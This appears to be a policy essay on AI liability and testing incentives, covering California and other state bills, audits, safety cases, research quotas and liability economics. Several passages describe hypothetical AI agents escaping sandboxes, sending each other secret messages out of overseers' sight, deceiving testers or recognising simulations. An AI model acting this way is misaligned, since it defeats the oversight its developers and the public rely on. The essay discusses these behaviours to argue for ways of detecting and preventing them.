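In court, an audit performed according to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can show the audit to the jury, which can still find the developer careless. According to BillTrack50, certification under an early version of the bill would have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the court would have assumed that the developer was careful unless the injured person produced enough evidence to the contrary. Claimants in negligence already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption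 would have changed less than it seems to, but it would have let a developer begin its defence with a certificate instead of an account of its testing.

Until the agency acts, developers can't know which standard an audit must follow to qualify. In June 2026 the bill still provided for a commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The final law omits the commission and mostly concerns criteria for choosing auditors, with working groups to help identify standards.

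An audit can also weaken the legal defence of the developer that pays for it. Once an auditor has reported a deficiency and a way to fix it, the developer knows about both, as Courtaulds did after its medical officer recommended ear protectors. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so it would still be available in many lawsuits.

### The case for a known standard

Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, doubts that juries can set good standards for AI. In its example, a juror must decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. The verdict would come from people without expertise, after the injury and too late to guide companies' decisions now. Fathom wants experts to keep updating a standard that companies can know in advance and meet at reasonable cost. The Raine case gives Fathom's argument some support, since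 no court has yet decided what testing OpenAI should have done.

The standard could fix the required level of care at current practice. Average British employers could rely on the noise code for years after scientists had shown that noise below its limit damaged hearing. Under SB 813, the working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. If the companies' engineers dominate, developers could help write the standard, follow it and then cite the audit in court. The court would then come close to judging them by their own custom. The words "not conclusive" are an important safeguard against this.

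As another safeguard, the June version of the bill separated a minimum standard from an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed the minimum and reflect emerging best practices. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to oversee standards for medicine, finance, infrastructure and everything else. That was a fair criticism of the commission, but not of having two tiers.

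There may also be too few people to carry out audits. Business groups told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warned of a shortage of qualified auditors, and of "accountability theatre" in which companies generate paperwork instead of making their systems safer. Demand for audits is still likely to grow. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

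Anthropic has proposed outside testing that is more demanding than a compliance audit. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such testing to be mandatory for the most powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Under a framework that Anthropic published with his essay, the evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish any disagreement with it. The evaluator could report that the whole industry's tests miss a danger, which an auditor tied to recognised standards has less reason to do.

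### What Congress could change

A federal law could override all of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the draft would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would check compliance and, unlike an Illinois auditor, would also have to assess whether the developer's framework was adequate.

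President Trump, by contrast, issued an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or wait for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. If Congress passed a national law that required only disclosure and displaced stricter state rules, Illinois would lose its audit requirement. Negligence claims would survive unless Congress barred them too.

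### Promises to do research

No state requires developers to fund safety research, so the companies largely decide how much to do. In the best-known promise, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to give a new team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team aimed to work out within that time how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. By then both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

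Even if OpenAI had kept its word, it would have given the team less than the pledge seemed to promise. In a hypothetical example, if the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it would have owed the team 20. If it then used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year, it would use 4,000 units over the four years, and the team's share would be 0.5 per cent. Any promise based on what a company already has will shrink as a share of its resources as the company grows. OpenAI also published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether it kept the pledge.

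Anthropic took a different approach in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. The company now publishes a roadmap of the safeguards and safety research it intends to complete. A goal such as a better method of finding jailbreaks is more informative than a share of computing power, because outsiders can ask whether the method exists. But the goals are not binding, and Anthropic chooses them, grades its own progress and can revise the plan. The new policy also weakened an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

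SB 53 could give such promises some legal force. A developer that writes a research commitment into its official framework has to comply with it, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer will probably advise leaving research out of the framework.

### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI said that a safety case should come before a frontier training run. A safety case starts from a claim, for example that training a particular model will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the sandbox will contain the model and that staff will notice and stop any escape in time. The developer then gives evidence for each.

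An ordinary test report lists only the dangers the developer looked for. In a good safety case, missing knowledge appears as a claim without support. If a developer can't show that its staff would notice agents sending each other secret messages, it can study the problem, redesign the sandbox so that agents can't communicate, or postpone the run. Nobody else has to prove that the agents would escape, much as nobody had to prove that the Kalkar reactor would melt down.

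A case made before training is harder to write because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to rely on smaller models, forecasts and trials of its containment. It may also have to plan to pause training partway through to test its predictions. SB 53 is less demanding, requiring a framework to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, by which time training may already have caused harm.

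The burden moves to the developer only if someone else can reject its safety case. In 1988 an explosion on the *Piper Alpha* oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator, and an installation can't operate until the regulator accepts its case. When an AI developer adopts safety cases voluntarily, it approves them itself.

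A safety case can also fail if nobody reads it critically. In 2006, a year after contractors completed a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the contractor had left 40 per cent of the hazards open.

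### A third of the research budget

A spending quota would be a more direct way to get safety research done. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, or at least $1 for every $2 spent on other AI research. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

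Outsiders can't tell how far the companies are from spending a third on safety, because the three state laws don't require developers to disclose their safety spending and no leading developer appears to publish an audited figure. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started a joint AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million, a small sum and one of the few that are public.

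The first difficulty is defining safety research. Bengio and his co-authors include work on making models honest, understanding how they work inside and testing them for dangerous abilities, but also on making AI serve a wide range of people. All this work is worthwhile, but a company could meet a broad quota without studying loss of control. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether routine tests of a company's own products count. If they do, a developer with large testing bills could meet the quota while producing little general knowledge.

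Safety spending is also hard to measure. Suppose a developer has an AI research budget of $9 billion and spends $600 million of it on safety. A one-third quota would require $3 billion. The developer could reach that target without any new studies by relabelling $1.5 billion of instruction training and $900 million of cybersecurity as safety research. It could also reclassify $3 billion of training as a production cost, which would reduce the budget to $6 billion and the quota to $2 billion. Counting hours of computing time instead would avoid some disputes about prices, but one training run can serve both a safety experiment and a product.

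Evidence from China suggests that companies do relabel spending. The government there gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu estimated that 24.2 per cent of the research spending these firms reported was for other expenses. An inspector of AI budgets would have a harder task than a Chinese tax official, because the inspector would have to judge what an experiment was for as well as whether it was research.

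The same study is also mildly encouraging, since most of the reported research was real. A quota would also reduce the risk that a developer falls behind by spending heavily on safety, because its competitors would have to spend too. However, a quota measures spending rather than results. If every developer had to increase its safety budget severalfold within a year, much of the money might go on higher salaries for the same researchers.

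### A levy, a shared institute or a duty to publish

Under a levy, the companies would no longer choose the projects. If six developers each spent $9 billion a year on AI research, a levy of 2 per cent would raise $1.08 billion for independent scientists. Developers could no longer relabel their own projects as safety work, though they could still understate their budgets. A levy on training computation would be harder to avoid, because developers already have to count the operations used in training to know whether SB 53 applies to them. Independent scientists would also need access to the developers' models to study them, so the law would have to require it.

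Companies can also fund research together, and the car industry offers a good precedent. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers set up the Health Effects Institute to study how exhaust fumes affect people. Each side pays half of the Institute's core costs, but the Institute chooses the scientists and publishes the results. After industry groups attacked two large studies that linked air pollution to early deaths, the Institute published a reanalysis in 2000 that largely confirmed the findings. The asbestos companies also shared the cost of research at Saranac, but they controlled publication.

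Joint research carries less legal risk than it did when the Justice Department sued the car makers. Since 1984, American companies that register a joint research project have been liable only for actual damages, rather than triple damages, if a court finds that the project broke competition law. A developer can refuse to fund a voluntary institute and still read its results, which is the main weakness of the voluntary model. A compulsory levy could fund the same institute without letting developers opt out of paying.

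A duty to publish would cost the least and would have made the Saranac tumour findings public. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by requiring summaries of risk assessments, although developers may redact them to protect trade secrets or public safety. Some redaction is necessary, since a paper on how a model helps people make a virus could itself be dangerous. Regulators and other developers could still receive such findings in confidence.

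However, a company that must publish bad news may prefer not to look for it, just as chemical makers had reason to avoid tests whose results they would have had to report. A duty to publish alone could therefore reduce research, so lawmakers would need to combine it with a levy or a duty to test.

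## What the cases share, and which rules make firms look for dangers

Companies that must publish bad news have a reason to avoid finding it. Other companies do too, because under many of the laws in this table someone else bears the losses caused by a firm's ignorance.

| Law or case | Knowledge standard | Testing duty | Research duty | Role of firm size | Who bears the cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
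| Asbestos, most US states | What an expert knew or reasonable tests would have shown | Yes | No | None | Victims, beyond that standard |
| Asbestos, New Jersey | Irrelevant | None needed | None needed | None | Manufacturer |
| Factory noise, Britain | What an average employer should know, plus what the firm understood | Weak | No | Indirect, through expert staff | Mostly workers |
| Minamata, Japan | Best knowledge and technology | Yes, and stop if in doubt | Not as such | None | Company |
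| Kalkar, Germany | Latest science | Yes, before operation | No, but a gap can block the licence | None | Operator |
| Coke ovens, US | What is feasible for the industry | Yes, measuring exposure | Ordered by the regulator, struck down in court | None | Workers, where controls fall short |
| Chemicals, EU | A complete file of data | Yes | No | None; depends on tonnage | Company, on paper |
| Product liability, EU | Most advanced accessible knowledge | In effect | No | None | Consumers, if nobody could have found the defect |
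| AI Code, EU | At least the state of the art | Yes | Encouraged only | Less paperwork for small firms | Developer, if its safety margin is honest |
| Negligence, US (Raine, Hugging Face) | What a reasonable developer should know | Yes, for foreseeable harm | No | None | Mostly victims |
| AI laws of three US states | Industry consensus | Developer describes its tests and must then run them | No | Main duties depend on revenue | Mostly the public |

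Nearly all these laws require a firm to test its own product, but none requires it to produce knowledge for its whole industry. The British duty on equipment makers to do "any necessary research" comes closest.

A firm's size matters less than one might expect. Courtaulds had to protect its workers sooner than its competitors did because of what its staff understood, not because it was large. Legislators use size mainly to decide which firms must file reports.

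The entries in the last column depend mostly on who loses when nobody has the knowledge. When an injured person must prove what a missing test would have shown, the firm usually loses nothing by not knowing. But a firm that must show its plant is safe before it can operate can lose its whole business if it lacks that knowledge.

### What the firm pays for not looking

Suppose a company is about to launch a product that has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden hazard. The hazard would cause $100 million of harm. Fixing it costs $5 million, but the company can't fix it without knowing what it is. A $3 million study is certain to find it.

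Without the study, the expected harm is $10 million. With it, the company spends $3 million and, one time in ten, another $5 million, which comes to $3.5 million on average. The study is therefore worth doing.

If the law holds the company liable only for dangers it knew about, the company pays nothing if it stays ignorant and $3.5 million if it looks, so it won't look. Under strict liability, staying ignorant costs it $10 million, so it does the study. The general reason is that strict liability makes a firm's total costs equal to society's, so the firm minimises both at once (Shavell 2002, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*). Negligence has the same effect here if courts treat skipping the study as careless.

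Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, applied this reasoning to the decision to investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report his finding that strict liability leads firms to acquire the right amount of information. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether the court considers the firm's decision to become informed or only its precautions.

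Research into dangers is worth doing only when it saves more than it costs. The study in the example saves $9.5 million, so if it cost $12 million, society would do better to accept the risk.

All this assumes that victims can prove their case, that the company can pay, and that the company bears all the harm it might prevent. If any of these assumptions fails, ignorance can be the cheaper choice even under strict liability:

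| Situation | Firm's expected cost if it stays ignorant | If it pays for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for known dangers only | $0 | $3.5 million |
| Strict liability, or negligence with a duty to investigate | $10 million | $3.5 million |
| Strict liability, but victims can prove the cause only 20% of the time | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Strict liability, but the firm has only $20 million | $2 million | $3.5 million |
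| Strict liability, with harm and repair shared by five equal firms | $2 million | $3.1 million |

### Who gains from a better test

Real studies sometimes miss hazards, so suppose the $3 million study would find an existing hazard only 60 per cent of the time. Under strict liability, the firm's expected cost is $7.3 million: $3 million for the study, $0.3 million for repairs and $4 million for the harm it fails to prevent. Under negligence, a firm that has run the best available study is not liable for harm from a hazard the study missed. Its expected cost is $3.3 million, and the victims bear the other $4 million.

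Suppose someone could invent a test that costs the same to run and finds the hazard 90 per cent of the time. Under strict liability, the firm's expected cost would fall to $4.45 million, so it would pay up to $2.85 million to develop the test. Under negligence, its expected cost would rise slightly, to $3.45 million, because it would find more hazards and have to fix them. Under negligence, then, a firm can have reason to use the best existing test but also a small reason to prefer that nobody invents a better one.

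*Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of how firms adopt safer technology. It recommends strict liability where the firm that causes the harm could adopt a technology that reduces it. Where courts use negligence, it recommends a standard that depends mainly on the safety a firm achieves, not on how much it spends, so that a firm that pays for an innovation gets the benefit. In the example, a court could require tests that find nine hazards out of ten, whatever they cost, but this would work only once somebody had shown that such tests were possible.

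Courts discourage innovation further when they judge firms by custom. The essay *Torts and Innovation* argues that reliance on custom penalises innovators and favours firms that copy conventional technology. An AI developer that replaced a familiar test with a better but unproven one would risk having to defend the change to a jury, while its competitors could argue that they had followed common practice.

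Strict liability is not the best rule in every model. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* studies inventions that change both the cost of precautions and the chance of an accident. It finds that the type of invention and the regulator's behaviour are key to how strict liability compares with other rules.

Courts can also reward research by judging products in hindsight. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examines how firms respond when courts assess a design using information that emerged only after the sale, with asbestos as the leading example. In the example here, a hindsight rule would work like strict liability, because the $5 million repair is clearly worthwhile once the hazard is known. When a repair would have cost more than the harm, a firm owes damages under strict liability but not under hindsight, because even with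 full knowledge it would have been right to leave the product alone. But a hindsight rule also makes firms pay for dangers that no study could have found, so most of the objections to *Beshada* apply to it too.

### When victims can't prove the cause

If victims can prove the cause of their injuries only 20 per cent of the time, the company expects to pay $2 million if it skips the study, which is less than the $3.5 million the study would cost. The study is worthwhile for the company only if victims can prove the cause more than 35 per cent of the time.

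This understates the problem, because the company's own study may supply the evidence that the victims lack. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) argued that American law in effect penalises safety research for this reason. A manufacturer that does no research on slow-developing diseases can generally avoid liability, since victims and government scientists are unlikely to do the research themselves. Courts offer no reliable immunity to a manufacturer that does the research, even if its testing programme is exemplary. Wagner reported that more than 80 per cent of the chemicals in commerce had undergone no toxicity research at all, and thought manufacturers were behaving rationally.

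Wagner separates uncertainty that a reasonable amount of research would remove from uncertainty that science can't remove at present. She takes an example of the second kind from another scholar. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to expose three million animals and keep three million more for comparison. Wagner doesn't blame manufacturers for not running a test that large. But she objects that courts make victims supply the evidence even when ordinary tests would have settled the question.

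More of the uncertainty about AI may be preventable. A developer could run three million simulated conversations for far less than it costs to house six million mice for two years. If a dangerous reply never appeared, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations of that kind. But real users may behave differently from simulated ones, and a model may recognise the simulation.

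How easily victims can prove causation depends on the kind of harm. Adam Raine's parents have his conversations with ChatGPT, and Hugging Face could trace what OpenAI's agents did on its servers. Wagner similarly notes that chemical injuries are much easier to trace when they appear at once. But if a chatbot made depression slightly worse in a million people, hardly any of them could prove it, and the victims of a terrorist attack could not easily prove which of several models had helped plan it. Developers have the least financial reason to study these kinds of harm.

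In *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), the evidence scholar Margaret Berger proposed making manufacturers liable for failing to develop and disclose important information about risk, without requiring victims to prove that the product could cause their illness. This would give firms a financial reason to look for dangers, but a firm might have to pay for illnesses its product did not cause. Makers of silicone breast implants, for example, had tested them poorly, yet later research did not support the claim that they caused the immune diseases for which many women had sued.

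*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) builds on a milder idea, Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court could make the defendant pay for the missing research. This remedy suits AI fairly well, because researchers can finish many studies of a model in weeks, whereas a study of cancer may take decades. But someone has to sue first, so the remedy comes too late to prevent the first injuries.

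### When the firm can't pay

A firm with $20 million can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. It therefore expects to lose $2 million if it stays ignorant, and the study is worth the money only to firms with more than $35 million to lose. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it might do. Even the richest AI developers might be judgment-proof against the worst accidents people fear.

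Ramakrishnan argues that negligence copes with this better than strict liability does, because a careful firm escapes liability altogether. In one of his examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion faces a 2 per cent risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose one of these safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
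|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The last two columns follow from his figures. Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme. If courts excuse developers that adopt the advanced programme, it will choose that one, since paying $50 million is better than an expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan is right about that. But he also thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, and on these figures it doesn't. The developer never expects to lose more than $100 million, so liability alone can't make it spend $200 million, even though that is by far the best choice for society.

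Liability can also make a firm in trouble more dangerous. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that has caused a ruinous accident may gamble on a risky new product before the case is decided, because success could save the company and another disaster would cost it little.

Compulsory insurance would provide the money to pay claims, but it can also discourage firms from looking for dangers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious firm may prefer not to learn how dangerous its activity is, even if the information is free. The firm might discover that it needs expensive precautions, whereas if it doesn't look, it can insure against both possibilities at an average price. An insurer can counter this by raising the premium after an accident, or by refusing to cover a model that no independent party has tested.

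Ramakrishnan suggests that a legislature could make a developer's directors and officers personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not used independent investigators. The people who decide whether to test would then have their own money at stake. But Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay out of their own pockets, largely because their companies had insured them. The law would probably have to limit that insurance for personal liability to have much effect.

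### When competitors share the benefit

Suppose five equal firms sell the same kind of product, and each would bear a fifth of the harm and of the repair cost. The study would save each firm $1.9 million but cost $3 million, so none would do it alone. It would save the five firms $9.5 million in total. If they split the cost, each would pay $0.6 million and come out $1.3 million ahead.

The number of firms affects whether any of them does the study. With three equal firms, the study would save each about $3.2 million, so any one of them would do it if it was sure the others wouldn't. A firm with about a third of the market would also pay for the study alone, however small its competitors were. Large firms therefore have an economic reason to do more research, even though the law rarely requires it of them.

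Few companies train frontier models, so the largest might find some general research worth paying for, but each would still prefer to wait for another to do it. This problem especially affects research on detecting models that deceive their testers, because every developer can use a method once somebody has published it. Such research also benefits people who aren't customers of any developer, and a firm takes their safety into account only if it would have to pay for their injuries.

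Publication also raises what the law expects of competitors, as the reports on the Hugging Face breach did. A developer that already takes precautions may therefore want to publish, because its competitors will have to pay for them too.

### What the evidence shows

The numerical example assumes that firms respond to expected liability. Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) provides related evidence by comparing American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At the average level in the sample, these costs seem to have increased spending on product research, relative to the firms' size, by about 15 per cent, but very high costs seem to have reduced it. Part of this pattern may reflect other differences between industries.

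Galasso and Luo studied a sudden increase in liability risk in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, many patients with jaw implants sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied the raw material, because the implants' maker was insolvent and they had nobody else to sue. Silicone suppliers also faced many claims over breast implants. Large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, because the sales were tiny compared with the risk. Patents on implants fell by 36 per cent relative to patents on other medical devices.

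The implant case is a warning about suing the company with the most money. The developer of a general model earns little from any one start-up that uses it in a medical app. If the developer had to pay for every mistake the app made, it might block medical uses without studying their dangers. But an AI developer could hardly withdraw from every use of its main product, whereas the implant suppliers could withdraw easily.

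The two studies counted research spending and patents, so they don't show whether firms looked harder for hidden dangers. A patent for a more comfortable implant counts as much as one for a safer implant. Wagner wrote in 1997 that nobody seemed to have studied how liability affects testing for slow-developing diseases, either with data or by systematically reading the cases. The argument that firms choose ignorance therefore rests mostly on theory, the lack of data on chemicals, and documents from industries such as asbestos.

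Lawsuits may also affect firms through publicity. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, defend negligence because its lawsuits produce information about how firms behaved. Customers and others learn which firms are careless and stop buying from them. In the example where victims can prove causation only 20 per cent of the time, the study becomes worthwhile if losing in court would also cost the firm more than $75 million in business.

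This effect is weaker against a firm that never did the study, because there is less to expose. It also depends on the facts becoming public, and many cases settle before that happens. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence lawsuits are useful in this way but doubts that a person with a good claim should have to pay for a long investigation to benefit the public. He adds that the families suing OpenAI already have reason to investigate its conduct, since proof of serious wrongdoing can increase what they receive.

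### Requiring tests, sharing research and protecting disclosure

Mandatory testing is the most direct remedy. It works even on firms that could never pay for the harm, and inspectors don't have to prove that the product hurt anyone. When victims can rarely prove the cause, or the firm has only $20 million, skipping the study saves the firm $1.5 million. The expected fine has to exceed that saving. If inspectors catch one offender in four, a fine of just over $6 million is enough, and a firm with $20 million can pay it.

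However, a firm could satisfy a careless inspector with a $100,000 study designed to find nothing. Many companies did roughly this under the European chemicals law. Mandatory testing therefore works better when good tests already exist, as they do for a chatbot's replies to a suicidal teenager over a long conversation, than when nobody yet knows how to test for the danger.

Extra damages are an alternative where no inspector is available. Ramakrishnan suggests them for developers that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or didn't use independent evaluators. If a court doubled the damages in the example with a 20 per cent chance of proof, staying ignorant would cost the firm $4 million, so it would do the study. Doubling the damages would not further deter a firm that would already lose all its assets.

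Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, propose rewarding compliance instead. Society would gather information in advance about how risky firms are, set standards based on it, and reduce or sometimes remove the liability of firms that comply. They propose this mainly because courts make mistakes, and fear of those mistakes discourages useful activity. Their proposal would answer Wagner's complaint that exemplary testing doesn't reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. But a firm with complete immunity gains nothing from a better test, just like a firm that has already run the accepted test under a negligence rule. So while the tests for AI are still poor, reducing liability is safer than removing it.

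Joint research is the best answer where the missing knowledge would help every developer, although firms can leave the work to others if the scheme is voluntary. If firms are liable only for known dangers, a firm may also refuse to join so that it doesn't learn about new ones. Voluntary cooperation will therefore work better where the law already penalises firms for not knowing about dangers, and a compulsory levy is more reliable where it doesn't.

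Protected disclosure means that victims can't use a firm's own findings against it in court. It matters most for products already in use. Suppose that, if the hazard exists, half the $100 million of harm has already happened, and that victims can prove causation 20 per cent of the time without the study and 90 per cent of the time with it. Ignorance costs the firm $2 million, as before, while looking costs it $8 million, mostly because the study helps people who are already injured win their cases. If the law keeps the study out of court, looking costs $4.5 million. Protection removes much of the penalty for looking, but not enough to make the firm look.

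Whether protecting a study is fair to the injured depends on whether the firm would have done it without protection. If it would not have, the injured lose nothing and other people are spared harm. If a law already requires the study, protection only takes evidence away from the injured, and their expected compensation falls from $4.5 million to $1 million.

The case for protecting reports is strongest for near misses, such as when an agent escapes its sandbox and is caught before it does any damage. Protecting these reports doesn't block anyone's legal claim, and other developers can learn from them.
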